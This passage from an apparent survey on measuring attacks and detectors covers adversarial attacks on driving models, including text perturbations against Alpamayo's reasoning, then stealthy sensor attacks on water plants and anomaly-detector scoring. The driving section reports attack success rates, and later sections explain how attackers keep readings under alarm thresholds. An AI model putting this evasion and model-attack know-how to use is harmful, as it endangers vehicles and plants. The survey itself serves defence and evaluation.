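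SIB also includes an attack that creates phantom signs. When success is averaged over frames on the original detector, SIB's hiding attack looks about three times as successful as its phantom attack. On the new scores, the phantom attack does better, with 87.6% against 45.1% for the hiding attack. Another design, which its inventors presented as a major improvement to phantom attacks, raised the average over frames by about 22% but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

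These scores depend heavily on t, which the study could not measure exactly. One second was long enough for the cars to memorise a sign, but a single frame might also be enough. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For an attack with 90% success at every distance over 30 metres, on a car travelling at 25 mph, SysHA is 75% if t is one second and 0.35% if t is 0.05 seconds. The averaged score is useful for ranking attacks, but not for predicting how well an attack would work on a particular car.

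Neither score covers an attack that makes the model read one sign as another, such as a 30 speed limit as an 80. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the system keeps the first or the last reading in memory.

### When small errors add up

An attack on STOP sign detection can fail even when the model misses the sign in many images, because one correct detection can outweigh those misses. In tasks such as steering, however, each error changes where the car is when it takes the next image, so small errors can accumulate.

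The water tank can show the same effect. Suppose the level sensor has failed and the plant calculates the level from the flow meters, with 30 litres a minute flowing in. An attacker makes the inflow reading 2% too low. The calculated level falls behind the true one by 0.6 mm a minute, far too little to trigger an alarm set at 5 cm in any one reading. After three hours, the gap is 10.8 cm. A pump set to stop at a calculated 70 cm would by then have filled the tank past its 80 cm rim.

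In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the text input alone had large effects in closed-loop driving. They tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which explain their reasoning in writing and plan a path. At each step, the attack added stray capitals, scrambled words or wrong characters, choosing one alteration at random rather than searching for the most harmful. It disrupted the car's path in up to 72% of simulated runs and increased collisions.

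One success rule accounts for effects that accumulate over several steps. At each step, the excess is how much further the attacked car is from its reference position than the same car without an attack. The attack succeeds if the average excess passes a threshold over any unbroken stretch of a minimum length. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the excess is zero for the first 80 and 2 metres for the last 20. The average over the whole run is 0.4 metres, below a threshold of 1 metre, so the attack would fail if the rule used that average. But the average over the last 20 steps is 2 metres, so the attack succeeds if the minimum length is 20 steps or fewer.

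However, choosing the worst stretch also captures chance differences. Two unattacked runs in the same simulator can diverge, and some stretch of one may pass the threshold. Scoring a second unattacked run by the same rule would show how much of the 72% is due to chance.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in Alpamayo's written reasoning and changes in the car's path. Attacks often altered the reasoning without altering the driving, and sometimes the car left its path while the reasoning stayed almost the same. The success rate for attacks on the reasoning, which reached 62% in closed-loop tests, therefore can't be used as a success rate for attacks on the driving.

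Other attacks have caused failures of whole vehicles. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes three white dots on the road that led cars into the opposite lane, and an attack called SlowTrack that made vehicles crash 95% of the time by slowing down their perception software. The search began with 9,748 papers, and only 21 met all the criteria, one of which was that a paper had to report a system-level failure. The 21 papers therefore can't be used to estimate how often a fooled model leads to such a failure.

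A system can also fail when its model is right. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), which cites the STOP-sign study as a central motivation, reports attacks on small robot cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. One attack replaced the steering command after the model had produced it. The car steered badly although the model's output was correct, so the ASR on the model would be zero. Another attack, PGD, altered the camera image, but its calculations ran on the car's own computer and also slowed the control loop. Some of the resulting harm may come from late commands rather than wrong ones, and a steering measure alone doesn't separate the two.

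### Why the other components matter

*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes in general terms how an attack on one model depends on the rest of the system. It represents the system as a set of states, each with its own models. The example is a car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. The attacker wants the car to reach a target state, in this case stopped, as soon as possible.

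In each state s, the attacker has a probability α of forcing a chosen action. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would normally have done. The chance of moving to a state s′ is therefore:

α × [1 if the forced action leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × [normal chance of moving to s′]

If an attacker can force a car to decelerate half the time, and the car would have decelerated 20% of the time anyway, the chance that it decelerates is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, so the attack raises the chance by 40 percentage points rather than 50.

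The best attack in one state depends on the models used in the next. Suppose an attacker can push a car from lane keeping into decelerating 90% of the time or into parking 50% of the time. The attacker can then make the car stop 20% of the time from decelerating and 60% of the time from parking. Ignoring what the car might do without an attack, the chance of a stop in two steps is 18% through decelerating and 30% through parking, so the attack that succeeds less often against the lane-keeping models is the better choice. If engineers then harden the parking models so that the 60% falls to 20%, the chance through parking drops to 10% and decelerating becomes the better route, even though the lane-keeping models have not changed.

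Choi and colleagues write that the attacker will favour the route with the smaller α. That looks like a slip, because by their definition a larger α means a more vulnerable model.

The same false detection can affect two cars differently. A car designed to be cautious slows down for a phantom obstacle and eventually stops, while one designed to keep moving if possible drives around it. A detector test would score the attack the same for both.

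The paper describes work in progress and reports no experiments. In the model, α is fixed for each state and a failed attack has no effect, whereas a real attack might cause a third action that nobody intended. Using the model on a real car would require measuring α for every state, but most published success rates come from a single detector tested on its own.

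## How much damage an undetected attacker can do

A detector can catch every attack in a test and still fail against someone who has studied it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed this on the SWaT water-treatment testbed in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They falsified a pH sensor's readings and took over the pump that adds acid, and one of their detectors caught every attack they tried. They then considered an attacker who knows the detector's model and threshold and always stays below that threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is 0% by definition. Lowering the threshold leaves that rate at 0%, but it forces the attacker to use a gentler attack, which does less harm. Control engineers therefore often measure how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, instead of precision or recall on recorded attacks.

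### Impact and resources

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review by Anand and colleagues, defines two metrics for such attackers. The impact metric is the largest loss of performance that a stealthy attacker can cause:

impact = largest J over all attacks for which f(r) ≤ τ

J is the loss, such as how far a water level strays from its target; f(r) is the statistic the detector calculates from the residual r; and τ is the alarm threshold.

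The review's example has seven connected tanks. The operator measures the level in tank 1, but performance depends on the level in tank 6. An attacker who alters the pump commands can move the level in tank 6 far from its target while the statistic for tank 1 stays below the threshold.

The resource metric is the smallest number of channels an attacker must alter to attack a particular channel without being detected. In the earlier tank example, an attacker who falsified the level also had to falsify the inflow. Anand and colleagues illustrate the metric with the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard model of a small power grid with 14 junctions and five generators. The operator measures voltage angles at six junctions, and the attacker can also manipulate electricity demand at four. For each generator, the table shows how many other actuators the attacker needs to keep the residual at exactly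 zero.

| Attacked generator | Other actuators needed | Likelihood of attack |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 4 | Medium |
| G2 | 2 | High |
| G3 | 5 | Low |
| G4 | 4 | Medium |
| G5 | 6 | Low |

The likelihoods are derived from the second column, not from records of attacks. They assume that attackers prefer attacks that need fewer components, which treats every actuator as equally hard to take over. If one stolen password gave access to all the actuators needed for G5, while those needed for G2 were at separately guarded sites, G5 could be the easier target. The table also doesn't show which attack would do the most damage.

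Anand and colleagues add that this metric can change drastically when the grid changes, for example when a small local grid disconnects. For large networks, the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning no fast general method is known, so engineers may have to use an upper bound. This is risky because an upper bound can make an attack look harder than it is.

### What counts as undetected

Under the simplest definition, an attack is stealthy if it keeps the residual within a limit at each check. A chi-squared detector, for example, divides the squared residual by the residual's normal variance and compares the result with a threshold. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm and the threshold is 9, the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds 0.3 cm.

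Noise causes occasional false alarms, so a detector that suddenly goes silent may arouse suspicion. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) therefore distinguishes zero-alarm attacks from "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms at the normal rate. The possible harm from a hidden attack has no limit, because if the operator expects one false alarm in every 1,000 checks, the attacker can use that alarm to falsify a reading by any amount. To get a finite limit, the study cuts off the most extreme residuals at a chosen probability. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) likewise calculates limits that hold only with a stated probability.

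A third definition does not depend on the detector. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the distribution of residuals under attack, p, differs from the normal distribution of residuals, q:

D = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] dx

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the residuals with and without an attack is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018), in *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack stealthy if its average divergence per time step is at most a chosen limit, ε. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and an attack shifts their mean by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²) per step. With σ = 0.1 cm, a shift of 0.05 cm gives a divergence of 0.125. The limit of 0.3 that Milošević and colleagues use in their example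 would allow a shift of up to 0.077 cm.

An attack can meet the definition's limit of 0.3 per step and still be fairly easy to recognise for someone who knows what to look for, because evidence accumulates. Over 11 steps the total can reach 3.3. An analyst who knew exactly which shift to look for would then typically find the readings about 27 times (e^3.3) as likely under an attack as under normal noise.

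### Two detectors on one tank

The amount of damage an undetected attacker can do may differ greatly between two detectors, even if they use the same model. Suppose the model predicts each water-level reading from the previous reading and the flows. If an attacker falsifies one reading without triggering an alarm, the next prediction starts from the false value, so small errors can add up.

The first detector handles each check separately and allows a residual of up to 0.5 cm. An attacker can report a level 0.5 cm below the prediction every time, so after 60 checks the reading is 30 cm too low.

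The second detector is a cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + |r| − b)

The allowance b, here 0.1 cm, stops ordinary noise from building up in S. The alarm sounds when S exceeds the threshold, 0.5 cm. An attacker can raise S to the threshold at the first check with an error of 0.6 cm, but can add only 0.1 cm at each later check without setting off the alarm.

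| | Each check alone | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Error allowed at the first check | 0.5 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Error allowed at each later check | 0.5 cm | 0.1 cm |
| Total drift after 60 checks | 30 cm | 6.5 cm |

Suppose the water starts at 10 cm and rises by 1 cm per check. After 60 checks it is at 70 cm, where the pump should stop. With the first detector, the attacker can report 40 cm, so the pump keeps running and the water reaches the rim ten checks later. With the second, the attacker can report no less than 63.5 cm, and the pump stops eight checks later with the water at 78 cm, 2 cm below the rim.

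The cumulative detector only slows the attacker down. If the tank filled half as fast, the hidden error would have enough time to cause an overflow.

This comparison also makes the first detector look worse than it is, because it produces far fewer false alarms. If the residual's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, the first detector gives a false alarm about once in 1.7 million checks and the cumulative detector roughly once in a thousand. Tightening the first detector's limit to about 0.33 cm would make the rates similar. The attacker could then create a drift of about 20 cm in 60 checks, which is well below 30 cm but still three times as much as with the cumulative detector.

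### Damage against false alarms

Urbina and colleagues propose plotting this trade-off as a curve. The vertical axis is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause. The horizontal axis is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by dividing the length of a normal run by the number of false alarms in it. Each detection threshold gives one point on the curve. A detector whose curve lies below another's allows less damage for the same frequency of false alarms.

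Some researchers use the time between false alarms instead of the false positive rate, because that rate depends on how many decisions a detector makes, and a cumulative detector can wait for more evidence before it decides. Telling operators to expect one false alarm an hour is also clearer than giving them a probability per decision.

In one test on the water-treatment plant, the controller stopped filling a tank at 0.8 m and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so an attacker had to hide an error of 0.3 m to cause an overflow. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With a detector that used each check separately, only very low thresholds prevented an overflow, and they caused many false alarms. A cumulative detector prevented an overflow with an expected 170 minutes between false alarms.

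The average of 170 minutes between false alarms is uncertain because it comes from only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from one to 13 hours.

The second test was on the pH of the plant's water, which damages the membranes and pipes if it falls below 5. When the detector used a linear model of the process, an undetected attacker could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. However, the curves for this test cover only detector settings with up to about two minutes between false alarms, and few operators would keep responding to an alarm that sounded so often.

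In data from a large US water utility, Urbina and colleagues found that the cumulative detector again allowed less deviation for the same time between false alarms. A prediction model that used two closely correlated signals reduced the deviation further if the attacker controlled only one of them.

The choice of how to measure deviation can change which controller appears safer. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues compared a proportional controller, which responds to the current error, with one that also responds to the accumulated error. When an attacker took over the actuators, the second controller eventually brought the grid back to its normal frequency, so the final deviation was zero. But the attacker could cause a larger temporary deviation than with the proportional controller. The second controller is therefore safer if lasting errors do the damage, but not if a sudden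 jump can break a generator.

### The share of damage a detector prevents

A related measure is transparency, which Gualandi and Papadopoulos, in *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, introduced in 2023:

transparency = worst deviation with the detector ÷ worst deviation without it × 100%

A good detector has low transparency. In a simulation of a weight on a damped spring, cutting transparency to 10% meant accepting a false alarm at least every three seconds. With 7.5 seconds between false alarms, transparency was about 20%.

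Lower transparency doesn't always mean a safer system. When Gualandi and Papadopoulos raised the limit on the actuator's force beyond a certain point, the worst undetected deviation stayed the same, but transparency kept falling, only because an attacker facing no detector could now do more damage.

They also compared zero-alarm attacks with attacks that raise alarms at the normal rate. With a false alarm expected every 30 samples, a run of 330 samples should contain about 11, so a run with none would be suspicious. The best zero-alarm attack moved the weight by 14.4 units, while an attack with ten alarms moved it by 15.45, or 7% more. Their method capped the residual even when an alarm sounded, so a less restricted attacker might move the weight further.

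Testing only one shape of attack can greatly understate the damage. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos compared an optimised attack with a geometric one, in which the false part of the reading grows exponentially. Earlier studies had found the geometric attack among the most damaging. In a spring system, the two did the same damage in attacks of up to about 60 steps. Beyond that, the geometric attack's damage stopped growing, while the optimised attack's damage kept growing up to 550 steps and ended up scoring orders of magnitude higher. The damage score squares the deviation, so a hundredfold difference in score is a tenfold difference in movement.

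*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* defines the attack margin as the share of worst-case undetected damage that a physical constraint removes. By the same calculation, switching to the cumulative detector in the water tank removes 1 − 6.5/30, or 78%, of that damage, but only about 68% when both detectors have the same false-alarm rate.

### Measuring damage to several variables

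Real plants have many levels, temperatures and flows, but each measure above follows only one quantity or adds several together. The reachable set contains every state that a stealthy attacker can bring about. For two tanks, it forms an area on a graph whose axes are the two tank levels.

*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems under Sensor Attacks (extended preprint)* (2018) proposes the volume of this set as a security metric. Calculating the volume for each combination of compromised sensors shows which sensors most need protection. The exact set is hard to compute, so the method encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and uses the ellipsoid's volume instead.

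A large volume isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose two tanks each have 10 cm between the normal water level and the rim. In one design, a stealthy attacker can shift the level by up to 12 cm in the first tank and 1 cm in the second. In another, the attacker can shift both levels by up to 5 cm. Only the first design can overflow, although its ellipse of reachable levels has an area of 38 square centimetres, compared with 79 for the second.

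The distance between the reachable set and the unsafe region avoids this problem. It is zero for the first design and 5 cm for the second. Calculating this distance requires someone to define the unsafe region, which is not necessary for calculating the volume.

Noise can push a system out of its safe region even without an attack, so Milošević and colleagues calculate the probability that a critical variable leaves that region under the worst stealthy attack. Their metric is the highest such probability for any one variable at any one time. This can be much lower than the probability that at least one critical variable leaves the region at some point during the attack.

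In a model of a chemical process with two unprotected communication links, the metric showed that the second link was more dangerous to leave unprotected if the attacker could only block signals. The first link was more dangerous to leave unprotected for three other types of attack, including replaying old readings and injecting false ones. An engineer who tested only one type of attack could therefore protect the wrong link.

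Longer replay attacks did more damage, but longer attacks that added a constant error to the signals could do less, because a constant error becomes harder to hide over time.

Output-to-output gain compares the total damage with the total residual:

gain = largest possible value of (sum of squared performance losses ÷ sum of squared residuals)

For instance, an attack that causes deviations of 3 and 4 cm with residuals of 0.3 and 0.4 cm has a ratio of 25/0.25, or 100. If no attack has a higher ratio, the gain is 100, and a detector that allows a total squared residual of 1 cm² allows a total squared deviation of 100 cm². The gain does not distinguish between one deviation of 10 cm, which is enough to fill the tank to the rim from 70 cm, and 100 harmless deviations of 1 cm, because both total 100 cm² when squared and summed.

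Engineers can also choose a controller that minimises the impact metric, but Anand and colleagues point out that if the plant is stable by itself, this can select a controller that ignores all its sensors, because false readings then have no effect. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) instead searches among equivalent versions of a controller for the one with the smallest bound on the states that stealthy attacks can reach.

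### What an infinite value means

For some systems, the impact metric is infinite, which means that in the mathematical model the attacker can cause any amount of damage without triggering an alarm.

One reason damage can go undetected is that some patterns of input cancel out at the sensors while the system's hidden state keeps changing. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes such attacks, called zero-dynamics attacks. At each step, the hidden deviation is multiplied by a factor that depends on the system, known as a zero. The deviation dies away if the factor is 0.9, but at 1.1 a deviation of 0.1 cm grows to about 30 cm in 60 steps. A zero is called unstable when its size is 1 or more.

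*On the Computation of Worst Attacks* (2017) shows that stealthy attacks of unlimited size are possible exactly when the link between the attack and the monitored signals has unstable zeros. These zeros can come from the process itself or from the way a digital controller samples it. Sampling signals at different rates can sometimes remove the problem for attacks on actuators, but not if the attacker controls every sensor.

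The damage an undetected attacker can do also depends on what the defender monitors. According to *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks* (2023), the worst-case impact in a network is finite only if at least one monitored node meets a condition on how directly the attack reaches it. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes zero-dynamics attacks as perfectly stealthy against detectors based on output residuals. This leaves open whether another kind of detector, such as one that checks the commands arriving at a pump, would detect them.

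An attacker who controls both sensors and actuators, and knows the process perfectly, can also cause unlimited damage. In the water tank, this attacker could keep the pump running and subtract the extra water from every level reading, so that the readings exactly matched the detector's predictions.

An infinite impact metric does not indicate how fast the damage occurs. If a hidden deviation of 0.1 cm grows by a factor of 1.01 at each step, it takes 463 steps to reach 10 cm, which is nearly eight hours at one step a minute. With a factor of 1.5, it takes only 12 minutes. The metric is infinite for both systems, but an operator who inspects the tank every hour would probably prevent an overflow only in the first.

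Infinite values also don't help in choosing between controllers. Researchers therefore limit the attack's duration or energy, or require the system to return to its normal state at the end. These restrictions can make the metric finite by excluding some attacks, but they don't make the system safer.

### Objections to worst-case metrics

Most of these metrics assume a linear system, in which doubling the attack doubles its effect. That is reasonable for the water level in a tank that is neither empty nor full, but less so for pH. Anand and colleagues found that work on nonlinear systems generally doesn't require the attack to be stealthy. Urbina and colleagues did require stealth in their pH tests, but experiments can only identify the worst of the attacks tried. The review also lists metrics for controllers designed from data as an open problem. A bound proved for a linear prediction model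 doesn't apply to a neural network that replaces it.

Most of these metrics are slow to compute for large systems, even linear ones. The computing time grows at least with the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the time by at least eight. The Swedish power grid, for example, has about 3,100 state variables.

A second objection is that no real attacker knows the model, the controller and the threshold perfectly. In their grid simulation, Urbina and colleagues even assumed that the attacker could predict how much electricity consumers would use next. One reply, the usual defence of white-box tests, is that weaker attackers who stay hidden can do no more damage than the worst case. Another is that some weaker attackers do just as much damage. In the chemical process, a replay attack through one of the links was as harmful as false data from an attacker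 who knew the full model.

Risk metrics drop the assumption of perfect knowledge. Suppose the operator isn't sure how a tank behaves, and calculates that a fully informed stealthy attacker could raise the water by 4 cm with 70% probability, by 8 cm with 25% and by 20 cm with 5%. Anand and colleagues describe several ways to summarise such a list:

| Risk measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
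| Expected loss | Average over all the possibilities | 5.8 cm |
| Value-at-risk, 90% | Smallest level that the loss stays within with at least 90% probability | 8 cm |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 90% | Average of losses at or above the value-at-risk | 10 cm |
| Worst case | Largest possible loss | 20 cm |

If the tank has 9 cm to spare, it appears safe by the first two measures but unsafe by the last two. For a tank of acid, using one of the last two seems sensible.

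If the attacker is the uncertain one, they must choose a single attack without knowing which version of the tank is real. The risk metric counts the attack's damage only in versions where it raises no alarm. Suppose one attack raises the water by 20 cm but stays hidden in only 20% of the versions, while another raises it by 6 cm and always stays hidden. The expected damage is 4 cm for the first and 6 cm for the second, so an attacker who wants the highest average would choose the second. The metric treats a detected attack as harmless, which is true only if the operator can stop it in time.

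Critics also point out that the bounds can be loose. An ellipsoid drawn around the reachable set includes states that the attacker can't reach, so it may exaggerate the danger. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* presents a geometric method that gives much tighter bounds. Searching for damaging attacks gives only a lower bound, because the search may miss the worst one. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* calls this bound conservative, but for a defender it is optimistic, since it may understate the danger.

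The two methods are most useful together. If a search finds an attack that raises the water by 6 cm and the outer bound is 9 cm, a tank with 10 cm to spare is safe under the model's assumptions. If the outer bound is 14 cm, the two results don't establish whether the tank is safe.

A more serious weakness may be the assumption that the attacker wants to stay hidden until the end. Milošević and colleagues mention ambush attacks, in which the attacker prepares in secret and then stops hiding. Suppose the attacker has built up a hidden error of 6.5 cm in the water tank's level reading, so the true level is 75.5 cm when the reading is 69 cm. The attacker then freezes the reading and the alarm sounds. With the water rising at 2 cm a minute, the operator has just over two minutes to stop the pump, compared with five and a half without the hidden error.

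## Scoring attack detectors

Researchers usually test a new detector on a recording that contains attacks, then compare its alarms with labels that mark when the attacks took place. They rarely measure the worst deviation the detector would let through. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers on detectors for industrial systems and found 186 different metrics or variants. About 90% of the metrics used score each time step or data packet separately. Another 157 papers gave no numerical detection results, only descriptions or graphs.

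SWaT, the physical-process recording that these papers used most, comes from the water-treatment testbed of the same name. It contains readings from more than 50 sensors and actuators, taken every second for eleven days. The first seven days are normal, and the last four include 36 attacks, such as shutting down a pump. BATADAL, from a competition held in 2016 and 2017, contains simulated readings of 43 variables in a water distribution network, covering a year of normal operation and 14 attacks.

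A typical detector learns from the normal part of the recording, then gives each later time step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The labels it has to match are uncertain. In SWaT, the effects of an attack can appear late and outlast the attack, so an alarm during the aftermath may count as false even though the water is still in an abnormal state.

### Accuracy and F1

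Attacks make up 12% of SWaT's test data, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 88% accurate. Lamberts and colleagues ran five published detectors on SWaT, and all of them were more than 75% accurate, but this does not show that any of them was useful.

The F1 score leaves out the normal steps on which the detector was rightly silent:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

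Here TP is the number of attack steps with an alarm, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attack steps without an alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0, but one that always raises an alarm scores 0.21 on SWaT, because its recall is 100% and its precision is 12%.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which few plant operators would choose. The F0.1 score puts far more weight on precision:

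F0.1 = 1.01 × precision × recall ÷ (0.01 × precision + recall)

The alarm system on the water tank had a precision of 31% and a recall of 90%, which gives an F1 of 0.46. Its F0.1 is 0.31, almost the same as its precision.

Neither score corrects for the length of attacks. In SWaT, a single attack of about ten hours accounts for 63% of all attack steps. Suppose one detector raises an alarm throughout that attack and misses the other 35, while another does the reverse. If neither raises a false alarm, the detector that found one attack has an F1 of 0.77 and the detector that found 35 has an F1 of 0.54.

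### Scores for many thresholds

F1 depends on the threshold, and many papers, including *Position* (2024), report F1 at the threshold that maximises it. Finding that threshold requires the attack labels, which an operator won't have in advance.

The area under the curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack step has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal step, with ties counting as half. For example, if two attack steps score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal steps score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack step has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5.

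AUC includes thresholds that no operator would accept. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports recall at a false positive rate of 1%. With one reading per second, that rate means 36 seconds of false alarms per hour of normal operation.

The two measures can rank two detectors in opposite orders. Suppose detector A scores half of the attack steps above every normal step and the other half at random. Detector B scores every attack step above 80% of normal steps but below the other 20%.

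| | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.75 | 50.5% |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 0% |

B has the higher AUC, but it can't detect anything until the operator accepts false alarms on a fifth of all normal steps.

Average precision, described earlier for object detectors, is stricter than AUC when attacks are rare. A random detector's average precision is roughly the share of steps that belong to attacks, or about 0.067 on the water-distribution dataset WADI. Shi and colleagues found that a detector called GeCo had an AUC of 0.675 on WADI, which looks moderately good, but an average precision of 0.099.

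### Point adjustment

An operator may need only one alarm to start investigating an attack. Point adjustment, a scoring rule based on this idea, counts every step of an attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any of them. The rule still counts false alarms one by one. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces it to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, including one attack of 100 steps. A detector raises one alarm during the attack and ten at other times.

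| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps counted as detected | 1 | 100 |
| Attack steps counted as missed | 99 | 0 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 9% | 91% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.018 | 0.952 |

Ten of the eleven alarms are still false, but precision is now 91% because the one true alarm counts a hundred times.

A detector can get the same benefit by guessing. If it raises an alarm at random on 5% of steps, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one step of a 100-step attack. With the expected 45 false alarms, its adjusted F1 is 0.82. Without the adjustment, it would be about 0.07.

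It is even easier to score well by guessing on SWaT, where a single ten-hour attack accounts for 63% of all attack steps. A detector that raises an alarm at random on one step in a thousand is practically certain to hit that attack, and point adjustment then counts all of the attack's steps as detected. The detector's adjusted F1 would be about 0.77 even if it missed every other attack.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues in 2022 confirmed the problem. Random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most benchmark datasets and the lowest F1 without adjustment, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024).

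*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends point adjustment, arguing that in a real plant, how often the score crosses the threshold matters little as long as the detector notices the anomaly. That is a good argument for counting attacks instead of time steps, but point adjustment still counts every time step of a detected attack, and compares the total with false alarms that it doesn't adjust in the same way.

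### Stricter versions

Several replacements for point adjustment still credit a detector with a whole attack when it flags only part of it, but they add conditions. PA%K, which *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) uses, counts every step of an attack as detected only if the detector raised an alarm on at least K% of them. K = 0 gives full point adjustment, and K = 100 means no adjustment. Since the choice of K is arbitrary, that paper calculates F1 for a range of K values and reports the area under the curve of F1 against K.

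A delay limit gives credit only if the first alarm comes within k steps of the start of the attack. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead reduces the credit gradually as the delay grows. Under this rule, the leading models it tested on SWaT scored lower than random alarms.

An event-level score counts each attack once, however long it lasts. Here are the results for the same eleven alarms, if the true one comes 30 steps after the attack begins and the false ones are all separate:

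| Score | Result | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for each step | 0.018 | Alarms throughout every attack |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.952 | One alarm at any time in each attack |
| PA%K, with K = 20 | 0.018 | Alarms on at least a fifth of an attack |
| Adjusted F1 with a delay limit of 5 steps | 0 | An alarm soon after the start |
| Event-level F1 | 0.167 | One alarm per attack and few false ones |
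| Share of attacks found | 100% | Any alarm in each attack, regardless of false ones |
| Detection latency | 30 steps | An early first alarm |

A delay limit set in steps allows different amounts of time in different datasets. Five steps are five seconds in data recorded every second, but 75 minutes in BATADAL, which has a reading every 15 minutes. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets limits from 3 to 150 steps on different datasets, partly to allow for imprecise labels. For a plant, the limit should be based on the physical process. The water tank described earlier overflows five minutes after the level reaches 70 cm, so an alarm after six minutes is too late whatever the sampling rate.

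### Scores based on intervals

Other replacements treat attacks and alarms as intervals of time. Range-based precision and recall measure how much the intervals overlap, then average over intervals instead of steps. If a detector covers all of a 900-step attack and misses a 100-step attack, its recall is 90% by steps but 50% when averaged over the two attacks.

eTaPR, short for enhanced time-series aware precision and recall, also gives each attack equal weight. Its version of precision gives diminishing credit as an alarm continues, so a detector gains little by leaving the alarm on.

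Affiliation scores give credit for alarms near an attack, even if they don't overlap it. Each alarm is assigned to the nearest attack, and its distance in time from that attack is compared with the distance expected from random alarms. This makes sense when the labels could be wrong by a few minutes, but random alarms also get high scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports a median affiliation F1 of 0.68 for a single random detector tested on 250 recordings.

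Even scores designed for time series tend to give more weight to long attacks. *DQE* (2026) compares a detector that finds one anomaly and covers most of its steps with another that finds every anomaly but covers fewer steps in total. Most existing metrics score the first higher. In a water plant, missing an attack altogether would usually be worse than detecting only part of it, though the first detector could deserve the higher score if the length of an alarm helped the operator locate the fault.

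### Detection latency

Detection latency is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm during it. A missed attack has no latency, so average latency covers only the attacks the detector found. If one detector finds all ten attacks after an average of 60 seconds and another finds only the two most obvious after 5 seconds, the second has the lower average. Papers therefore also need to report the share of attacks found.

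Lowering a detector's threshold shortens its latency but causes more false alarms, so *Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors* (Puccetti and Ceccarelli, 2024) proposes comparing latency at a fixed false positive rate. Puccetti and Ceccarelli tested detectors on ROSpace, a recording of attacks on an embedded system for public transport. XGBoost had a recall of 99.1% and an F1 of 0.952 but found only half of the attacks.

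The reason was again the length of the attacks. XGBoost detected 99.9% of the data points in one kind of flooding attack, which averaged almost 400,000 points, but none in another kind, which averaged only 51. The F1 may also have been calculated at a different threshold from the one used for latency. The study limited the false positive rate to 1%, but the accuracy, recall and F1 it reports for XGBoost together imply a rate of about 25%.

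A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a faster alarm either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on controllers that learn by trial and error. When the anomaly was a delay in the controller's observations, the detector with the best AUC (0.697) took 322.8 steps on average to raise an alarm. The fastest took 72.6 steps, but its AUC was 0.533, barely better than chance. Its speed may come mostly from raising alarms too readily.

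### How the choice of score changes the ranking

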